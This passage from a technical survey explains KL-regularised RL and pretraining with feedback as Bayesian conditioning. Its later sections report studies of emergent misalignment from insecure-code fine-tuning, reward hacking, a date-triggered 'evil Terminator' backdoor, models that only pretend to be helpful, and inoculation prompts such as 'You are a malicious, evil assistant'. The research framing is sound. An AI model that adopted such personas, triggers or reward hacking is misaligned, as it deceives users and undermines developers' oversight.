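∇E_π[k(x)] = E_π[∇k(x)] + E_π[k(x) · ∇log π(x)]

If a programmer adds the estimate to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the result contains only the first part, while subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the second. The table shows what each choice penalises when a text is treated as a single unit. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

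| Estimate | Where the code puts it | What training penalises on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | KL(π, π0), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | KL(π, π0) − KL(π0, π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | KL(π0, π) | Stable |

For K1, the first part of the gradient is the average of ∇log π(x), which is zero. K1 in the reward is therefore correct, while K1 in the loss adds noise and no restraint. For K3 in the loss, the average is

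E_π[−ρ(x) · ∇log π(x)] = −Σ π0(x) · ∇log π(x) = ∇KL(π0, π)

which is the divergence in the opposite order. K3 in the reward gives the intended gradient minus this one, so it penalises one divergence and rewards the other. In the two-reply example from the beginning, a model that narrows an even split to 99–1 should pay 0.64β. Here it would gain 0.97β, because 0.64 − 1.61 is −0.97. The bonus grows without limit as the probability of a reply approaches zero, which probably contributes to the collapse that Shah and colleagues observed at every β they tried.

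The most important case is K3 in the loss, because GRPO uses it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, regard this as a bug rather than a design choice, since the restraint comes entirely from a term that programmers added to reduce noise. For whole texts, the resulting optimum is

π(x) = β · π0(x)/(Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. A text's weight now depends on its reward through a fraction instead of an exponential. In the "Paris" example, where 0.05% of the original model's texts pass, the two targets have these pass rates:

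| β | Posterior | Target with K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.05 | over 99.999% | 95% |

With a yes-or-no reward, the mistake still produces a posterior, but for a different β, because all passing texts share one weight and all failing texts share another. At a nominal β of 0.05, the second target is the posterior for β = 0.095. With graded rewards, there is generally no β for which the second target matches the posterior.

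Language models add a complication because software usually computes the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the gradient for a whole text should charge each token for the divergence at that token and at all later ones:

Σₜ (log(1/ρₜ) + log(1/ρₜ₊₁) + …) · ∇log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where ρₜ is the ratio for token t. Losses that treat each token separately keep only the first term in the bracket. A word that leads the text into unfamiliar territory then costs only its own divergence, not the divergence that follows from it. With K3, the token losses also average over texts from the current model rather than the reference model, so they do not correspond exactly to the formula with Λ either. Zhang et al., in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify a further error in GRPO's penalty when the texts come from an older version of the model: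 the code does not correct for the difference between the two versions.

How much these errors matter depends on how far training moves the model. In a test with 100 possible outputs, where Tang and Munos could compute the posterior, correct gradients brought the model closer to it as the number of samples grew. Using K3 in the loss led the model to the other target. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence. Near the reference model, the two orders of the divergence are almost equal. The methods differed clearly when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the two models start far apart. K3 in the loss made little progress, and gradients for whole texts worked best.

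Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than those trained with K3 in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. They recommend the unbiased version, K1 in the reward, as the default.

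The comparison has a weakness, because the same β restrains the two versions by different amounts. If the original model passes half the time, then at β = 0.05 the target for K3 in the loss still fails 2.4% of the time, while the posterior fails about two times in a billion. Since lower values of β gave better scores for both versions, K1's advantage may come partly from a weaker pull towards the reference model. Tuning β separately for each version would show whether it does.

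### Training without a penalty

Developers who drop the penalty avoid these errors. Dymetman cites two methods from 2025 that do this, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same year, used GRPO with a penalty. Readers therefore can't tell from an algorithm's name alone whether a model's training objective contained a prior.

Without a penalty, a model can still stay near its starting point. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of Gao's work on over-optimisation, has argued that small policy steps regularise a model implicitly. This effect can be calculated exactly for an idealised algorithm, policy mirror descent. Each step maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, with weight β, measured from the current model rather than the original, and so reweights the current model. By the earlier formula for repeated rounds, k exact steps produce the posterior for β/k.

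The model then passes through a series of posteriors, each a stronger update than the last, and the stopping point determines the strength of the final update, as β otherwise would. Training does not target any particular posterior, and if it continues indefinitely, the model approaches the filtered model or the single best reply. Real training also cannot take exact steps. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that each step requires the normalising constant, which is hard to estimate reliably from limited samples.

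Plain policy gradients follow a different path even when the steps are tiny and the gradients exact. Suppose a model has three replies with a separate adjustable score for each, and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way. Replies A and B are correct and start at 40% and 10%, and the third is wrong. The gradient changes each score at a rate of

π(x) · (r(x) − average reward)

A and B earn the same reward, but A's score rises four times as fast at first because the model produces A four times as often. The table compares the two paths when the model reaches 99% accuracy.

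| | A | B | Wrong reply | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 4 |
| Posterior (exact mirror descent) | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 4 |
| Plain policy gradient | 95.8% | 3.2% | 1% | 30 |

Continuing to train would increase the ratio further. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group would change how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes. A real network shares its parameters among replies, so the numbers would differ, but the tendency to favour replies that are already common does not require sampling noise, an inadequate network or a poor reward. This supports the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that maximising average reward causes the tendency, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. That paper's remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage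 of common answers and makes the probabilities of outcomes proportional to their rewards.

Hilton's point therefore holds for the distance from the original model, but small steps alone do not preserve the mix of correct answers. A penalty can preserve it, but in the proof-writing experiment of Kruszewski and colleagues, the penalty also lowered GRPO's accuracy on single attempts. Developers who care mainly about the first answer therefore have a reason to drop it.

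The penalty can also keep training stable, a benefit unrelated to Bayes' rule. Large training runs often save time by generating replies with slightly outdated copies of the model. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles this way. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005. None of the four versions of the penalty has the correct gradient in this setting, so the benefit seems to come from a rough pull towards a fixed model rather than from accurate convergence to a posterior.

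### Agents in uncertain environments

Even with a perfectly coded penalty, reinforcement learning departs from the posterior when chance affects the outcome. An agent that uses tools or talks to people chooses only part of the transcript. The rest, such as web pages, error messages and other people's replies, comes from the environment. Bayesian conditioning on a high reward changes the probabilities of everything in the transcript, including events the agent cannot control.

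Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 20% chance of 3 and an 80% chance of nothing. The prior gives each action 50%, and β = 0.5. The two approaches weight an action a differently:

Conditioning: π0(a) · average of exp(r/β) over the outcomes of a

KL-regularised reinforcement learning: π0(a) · exp(average of r over the outcomes of a, divided by β)

| | Sure reward | Gamble |
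|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Factor under conditioning | e² = 7.4 | 0.2 · e⁶ + 0.8 = 81.5 |
| Factor under reinforcement learning | e² = 7.4 | e^1.2 = 3.3 |
| Probability under conditioning | 8% | 92% |
| Probability under reinforcement learning | 69% | 31% |

Conditioning favours the gamble because it also raises the probability that the gamble pays off, from 20% to 99%. This is a reasonable inference about the past, since an agent reported to have earned a high reward probably gambled and won. It is a poor basis for choosing actions, because the gamble still pays off only 20% of the time. An agent that follows these probabilities earns 0.63 on average, less than the original agent's 0.80, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning earns 0.88.

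Levine's tutorial explains the difference in terms of variational inference. KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the distribution over transcripts closest to the posterior, but it can change only the action probabilities, while the environment's stay fixed. In the example, the best agent it can find is still 2.1 nats from the posterior, because the posterior makes lucky outcomes more likely than any choice of actions could. Maximising the objective is still equivalent to getting as close as possible to the posterior, but the agent can no longer reach it, and someone who wants a high average reward should not want it to.

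Developers can make this mistake without writing down a posterior. Suppose they record 100 attempts by the original agent, keep the ten with the highest reward and fine-tune on them. The agent gambled in about 50 attempts and won about ten of those gambles, so the selected transcripts contain only winning gambles. The fine-tuned agent always gambles and earns 0.6 on average. Paster and colleagues (2022) identified this failure in agents that learn to act by conditioning on a desired total reward, and proposed conditioning instead on average results that do not depend on chance in the environment.

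Luck does no harm when choosing the best of several completed attempts if only the chosen one takes effect. A programmer who runs an agent ten times in separate copies of a project can keep the version that works, however lucky it was, because that version already exists. The error arises when training makes an action more likely because of a lucky result. Averaging the reward over several runs of the same action before comparing actions removes most of this error, though it takes a lot of compute for agents whose tasks last hours.

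## Conditioning on preferences during pretraining

Developers can use preferences during pretraining by scoring the collected text and letting the scores affect how a new model learns from it. The prior is then the distribution of the collected text, p(x), rather than that of a trained model.

### Reweighting the training text

Suppose a classifier labels every text as good or bad. By Bayes' rule,

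p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

This is the earlier posterior formula with the reward log p(good | x) and β = 1. Z becomes p(good), the share of texts labelled good, which developers can find by counting.

The texts labelled good are already samples from this posterior, so a new model can train on them directly, without a special sampling method. Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this works even for kinds of text that no existing model produces, as long as people have written them.

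Filtering applies the formula with a hard cut, as in the filtered model. Developers discard every text that scores below a threshold.

Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a tag for "good" or "bad" in front of each passage. The network learns

p(tag, x) = p(tag) · p(x | tag)

which includes both p(x | good) and p(x | bad). To get good text, the software starts generation with the good tag.

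If both methods label the same passages with the same threshold, they have the same target. Adding bad text to the collection would change p(x) and p(good) but not p(x | good), so in theory bad text is irrelevant to a model that will only write good text. If keeping it helps, the network must be learning something from bad passages that it can use in good ones, such as vocabulary, facts or what makes a passage bad.

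Labelling whole texts lets a model favour openings that are less likely to lead to offensive sentences, but tagging each sentence separately does not. Suppose two inoffensive opening sentences are equally common, but an offensive sentence follows the first 1% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Conditioning on the whole text being inoffensive gives the first opening a probability of 66%. Conditioning on one tag at a time still gives each opening 50%, because the opening's tag carries no information about the next sentence.

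### Five ways to pretrain with feedback

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use feedback. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The models had to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. Automatic tools, rather than human judges, scored each sentence or line of code.

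| Objective | Treatment of a low-scoring passage |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Developers remove documents with a low average score and repeat the others to fill the token budget |
| Conditional training | The model learns the passage after a bad tag |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes the passage's tokens less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | The passage counts in proportion to exp(score/β) |
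| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but with the score measured against the model's own estimate of it |

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between satisfying preferences and preserving general ability. The average toxicity of 4,096 unprompted samples was 0.0011 after conditional training, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The researchers estimated KL(GPT-3, model) to measure general ability, treating a lower value as a sign of greater ability. No other feedback objective beat conditional training on both preferences and ability on any of the three tasks. Conditional training was also slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly as good on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning, but its samples used a less varied vocabulary.

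Other objectives did better on some measures. Filtering produced the fewest style violations in code and was the only feedback objective that matched ordinary pretraining on a set of programming problems when models had 100 attempts. However, it had the largest KL divergence from the reference models on code and personal information. Unlikelihood training resisted adversarial prompts best on toxicity but worst on personal information.

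Reward-weighted regression follows the posterior formula most literally, with collected text as the prior and exp(score/β) as the evidence. Yet models trained with it scored only slightly better and lost considerable general ability. A large β would explain the small improvement but not the loss, because it would also keep the model close to ordinary pretraining. The formula describes what each objective would produce with unlimited data and a perfect network, and these small models were evidently far from that ideal.

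Korbak and colleagues tested the models with prompts that InstructGPT wrote to elicit bad outputs, using earlier successful prompts as examples. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. But all the models' scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

Google soon used the idea in PaLM 2, a much larger model. Korbak and colleagues report that adding control tokens to only a fraction of the model's pretraining data gave good results on toxicity.

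### Errors in the labels

A classifier's mistakes become part of the posterior. Suppose 1% of texts are offensive, and the classifier misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 0.11% of the texts tagged as good are then offensive, down from 1%, but those that remain are all of kinds the classifier can't recognise.

The mix of harmless texts changes too. If the classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless texts in one dialect and 5% of other harmless texts, the dialect becomes 26% less common relative to the rest. Korbak and colleagues used the same tools to label the training data and to score the trained models, so their results can't reveal either kind of error.

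Newer methods use more detailed labels. *Introspective X Training* (2026) places one of five quality labels, or a full written critique, before each document. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a post-trained model judges possible continuations during pretraining. Unlike a binary tag, a critique can explain why a document is poor, but it also adds more of the judging model's errors to the evidence.

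### Competition between the tag and the context

The text so far is also evidence about what comes next, and it can work against the tag. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label for the source f, the model has to infer the source from the context c:

p(next token | c) = Σ p(next token | c, f) · p(f | c)

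The sum runs over the two sources. The context determines p(f | c), so whoever writes the context can shift the model towards Reddit with a few sentences in the style of Reddit. If the label is an input, the prediction no longer depends on p(f | c).

In practice, a network may still follow a hostile context even when given the good tag. After nine insulting sentences, the tenth is nearly always insulting too, so a bad tag on it adds little information, and good tags rarely appear there in training. The formula defines p(x | c, good) even for a hostile context, but the network has few examples to learn it from. This probably helps explain why adversarial prompts kept getting more effective against the models Korbak's team trained.

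Castillo's team makes the labels more informative by splicing together segments of different documents, so that the context predicts less of what follows. The labels come from a vocabulary of 844 groups of semantic features. Their 3-billion-parameter model processes these labels through a separate network that the text cannot influence. They report that the model withstands adversarial prompts that defeat ordinary prompting and activation steering in comparable open models. A 400-million-parameter version beat a conventional model of the same size trained with a matched recipe.

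### Removing harmful behaviour

Filtering pretraining data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 to 5. They tested each model after instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and further training on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

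| Pretraining data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The conditioning formula helps to explain the second row. For a prompt q,

p(x | q, good) = p(x | q) · p(good | q, x) / p(good | q)

If q is a harmful request, almost every web text that contains it is unsafe, so p(good | q) is close to zero. Filtering then leaves the model with hardly any examples of how to respond to q, so it has to generalise from harmless requests, where the usual response is to help.

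The later rows do more than condition on preferences. Bayes' rule can only reweight texts already in the collection, but the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons are new. These new texts change the prior and account for most of the improvement in the table.

Maini's team then added a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text. During generation, the software keeps several candidate continuations and drops the half most likely to produce the tag next. The tag works as a built-in classifier, much like the look-ahead function in sequential Monte Carlo. This method reduced compliance to about 8%.

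In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad text is useful for training a model that should write only good text. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, to make up as much as 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a test scored from 0 to 100.

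| Method after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the network's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The formula predicts the first row, since a collection with more toxic text should give a more toxic model. It doesn't predict the other rows. With perfect labels and perfect learning, p(x | good) would be the same in both columns.

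Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network represents toxicity. Simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan posts, which suggests that the model separates toxicity more clearly from other concepts. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, then shrank. Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, noticeably so when the steering was strong but only slightly when it was weak.

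The experiment tested two kinds of conditional training, one that tagged posts with numerical toxicity scores and one that tagged them with a sentence stating whether the post was toxic. They scored 22.0 and 19.0 respectively on ToxiGen. On a second test, they still scored 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2 for the clean model and 20.1 for the model with 4chan data under weak steering. Tags worked less consistently here than in the experiments by Korbak's team.

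### Removing knowledge

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in a final training stage. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in that final stage.

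The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Such training had taken a few hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

Conditional training would be a poor choice for this purpose. A model that has learned p(x | bad) still contains the knowledge, and anyone who can choose the tag can ask for it. This matters most for open models, because their developers can't control what users put in the prompt.

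The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, because reading a passage is a general skill that they had learned from other text. A separate method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and such passages used together.

O'Brien's team hypothesises that filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so developers can remove most of its sources. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. This would reconcile the team's results with those of Li's and Maini's teams.

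Filtering out knowledge also removes harmless uses of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that the method is more effective with larger models. The labels are still approximate, because the classifier detects text related to a dangerous subject rather than text that would make a model more dangerous.

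### Text about AI systems

A tag for inoffensive text describes a passage, not the behaviour of an assistant. A polite encyclopaedia article and polite instructions for fraud could both receive the good tag. Most web text also has nothing to do with whether an assistant should deceive its developers or accept being shut down.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the training text about AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and asked each to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in several thousand scenarios. They based 2,671 of these on articles about AI safety, and for those they generated documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

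| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A frequency argument predicts the last row. Suppose 0.1% of the original text shows an AI making this kind of choice, and the AI is misaligned in 45% of it. Adding ten times that amount of text about aligned AI would lower the misaligned share to 4%. Adding the same amount about misaligned AI should raise the share to 95%, but it rose only to 51%. The models evidently did not just reproduce the frequencies in the relevant text.

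The improvement on textbook scenarios suggests that the models learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. However, every test was a single question with two options, and a model that picks the aligned option might still act differently during a long task. The added text also lowered average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability by two to four percentage points.

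### Persistence and timing

The formula for repeated updates implies that the effects of pretraining should last, because the prior remains a factor in every later posterior. Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. They gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, then tested them with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added text about aligned AI.

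If later training and the prompt had multiplied every model's odds of misalignment by the same factor, the fall from 45% to 34% would imply a fall from 9% to about 6% for the second model, and a final rate of about 40% for the model that had read about misaligned AI. That model instead ended up with a lower rate than the unfiltered one. Exposure to misaligned behaviour may have made it easier to train away, as exposure to toxic posts did for toxicity in the experiments of Li's team.

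Further training can also expose differences that a first safety test misses. After instruction tuning, all the models that Maini and colleagues tested complied with very few harmful requests. Training on school mathematics then nearly quadrupled the compliance rate of the model with ordinary pretraining, while the rates of the models with safety pretraining changed much less. After the mathematics training, the compliance rate was about 30% for a model trained with the warning tag only during instruction tuning, compared with 8% for a model trained with the tag from pretraining onward. Part of this gap probably comes from the rewritten data, because the model that got the tag late had ordinary pretraining without that data.

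Korbak and colleagues found that feedback throughout pretraining worked better than feedback only at the end. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this advantage, since the order of updates doesn't affect the posterior. For personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half of the tokens and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. Under adversarial prompting, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as a model given feedback only late in training was after one.

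Models that received feedback late also received less of it in total, so this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The late stage also used supervised methods. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it performed worse, so the experiment doesn't compare feedback during pretraining to a successful RLHF run.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best starting point depends on how developers use the model. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the methods of Maini's team at the start, after 20% or after 60% of training, using only safe text before that point. Under ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, although they saw less safety material than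 the one that started at the beginning. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. When the warning tag was used to guide generation, starting at the beginning worked best. A network may need more training to predict a tag reliably than to learn a behavior from examples.

Adding new documents late in training can also be enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines this approach, alignment midtraining, as training a base model on alignment-relevant documents, generally before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tice's team added about 500 million tokens of text about aligned AI in the last 1% of base-model training. After the usual later training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as much such text throughout pretraining. Developers can therefore get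 most of the benefit by training an existing base model further, at a small fraction of the cost of a new one.

It is unknown how long the benefit lasts under heavier training. Tice's team did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which moves many current models much further from their base models. They also found that text about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples behaves badly in unrelated situations.

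## Whether a fine-tuned model behaves like a conditioned predictor

The posterior π* describes how an optimally trained model would answer the prompts used in training. It does not specify how the network produces those answers or how it responds to other prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor of text and that training has only changed the condition under which it predicts. The main alternative is that training has turned the predictor into an agent, a system that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal.

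The theorem about the optimum doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned model behaves like a conditioned predictor or an agent. If a predictor and an agent give the same distribution of replies to every training prompt, they receive the same reward and KL penalty, and therefore have the same J, yet they may act differently on a prompt that training never included. The difference matters for safety because developers can make a predictor safer by choosing a better condition, whereas an agent might pursue its goal under any condition. Hubinger and colleagues considered the conditioned-predictor hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

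### A posterior over writers

The earlier model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit had to infer the source of a text in order to predict what came next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats predictive models in general as inferring hidden facts of this kind. In the simplest version, the only hidden fact is the kind of writer, c:

P(text | data) = Σ P(text | c) · P(c | data)

The sum runs over kinds of writer, including fictional characters and AI systems. P(c | data) is a posterior over these kinds of writer, so it is distinct from π*, which is a posterior over texts.

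If the prior over texts is a mixture of writers, reweighting the texts by reward also reweights the writers. Each writer's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the texts that writer would produce. With a yes-or-no filter, if one writer's texts pass twice as often as another's, the odds of the first writer relative to the second double. But this calculation applies to one prompt at a time. The conditioning hypothesis also assumes that the same writers produce the replies to all prompts, so evidence from one kind of prompt changes the predictions for every other kind.

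Even if that assumption is right, the reward may not determine which writer the model ends up predicting, just as it left several conditions open in the earlier example of beautiful images. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a reward for helpfulness fits both "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful". Suppose pretraining makes the first 99 times as probable as the second, and both would write the same replies to every training prompt. Their likelihoods are then equal, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million examples. Only a different prior, or evidence from situations where the two would act differently, can change the odds. This is one reason text about AI systems in the pretraining data could matter so much.

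### Learning from insecure code

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on programs with security flaws, which it presents to users without comment. Consider three kinds of programmer. A malicious one writes such a program half the time, a careless one 40% of the time and a competent one 1% of the time. If the examples are independent given the writer, Bayes' rule gives these shares:

| Insecure examples seen | Malicious | Careless | Competent |
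|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 1 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| 5 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 20 | 82% | 18% | 0% |

The first few examples rule out competence. Malice gains on carelessness more slowly, because each example favours it by a factor of only 1.25, but 20 examples together favour it by a factor of 87. If malicious writers express a wish to harm people in half of their answers to some unrelated question, and other writers never do, the rate of such answers rises from 0.5% to 41%, even though none of the training examples mentions harming people.

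Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned aligned models on assistant replies containing insecure code, and the models began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. These controls are evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning on code erodes earlier safety training. The educational control is more informative, because a well-meaning teacher would also write flawed code for a lesson.

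A second set of experiments by Betley's group, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), involved hidden facts other than malice. *The persona selection model* describes two of its results. A model trained to use archaic bird names could then answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film. In Bayesian terms, the training data had identified the character, and the date then selected a version of that character whose behaviour was not in the data.

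Researchers have also looked inside networks for representations of the writers they imitate, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature that most strongly steered GPT-4o towards misalignment was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the base model, where the documents that activated this feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models back almost to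 normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These results support the claim that fine-tuning selects something the base model had already learned, but they are weaker evidence that the selection follows the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning sets of this kind contain thousands of examples. In the three-writer calculation, that many would make malice practically certain, yet the fine-tuned models give misaligned answers only some of the time. Counting each example as a fraction of an independent observation would repair the calculation. Reinforcement learning with a small β instead counts the same evidence many times, as explained earlier. But if an example can have any weight, the size of the effect no longer tests the theory.

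### Inoculation prompting

The posterior over writers depends on the relative likelihoods, which a prompt can change. If the user asks for insecure code, all three programmers might supply it 90% of the time. The likelihoods are then equal, and the shares stay at 1%, 19% and 80% however many examples follow. If a less effective request makes the malicious writer comply 50% of the time and the others 45%, 20 examples raise the malicious share from 1% to about 8%, still far below 82%.

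Two teams turned this idea into a training method in 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings and found that it reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were also better at keeping the model from learning it, as the calculation implies.

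Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English and often in capitals. When they began with a prompt about capital letters instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

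They then reproduced emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flawed tests) and unpopular tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

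One experiment by Tan and colleagues tested the role of the model's expectations more directly. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" protected against learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although it had no such effect without the first stage. "You are Alice" was much less effective at preventing the model from learning to write in capitals, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

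These results fit the Bayesian account, but they also fit a simpler explanation that doesn't involve writers. Next-token training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way, arguing that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model as a whole to change.

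The protection is also incomplete, although the three-writer model predicts that equal likelihoods should leave the language model unchanged under every later prompt. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code by adding a one-line system prompt about code security that did not ask for harm. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, still gave misaligned answers under some benign system prompts.

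A richer set of writers could account for this. The inoculated examples are as likely to come from an assistant that is harmful only in certain contexts as from an obedient one, so training would not reduce the harmful assistant's share relative to the obedient one's. But one can invent such a writer after almost any result. Explaining the effect of the unpopular tastes raises the same problem. Perhaps people who say they love bad recorder playing are often insincere or hostile, but few would have predicted misalignment from that dataset.

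In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more definite structure, in which a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context and local personas that particular prompts evoke. Training in a context close to the default should change the default persona, so its effects should spread widely, while the effects of training in a distant context should stay local. To test this, they trained two small open models on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each model's average activations under each prompt were from those under the default. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed in its training context, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

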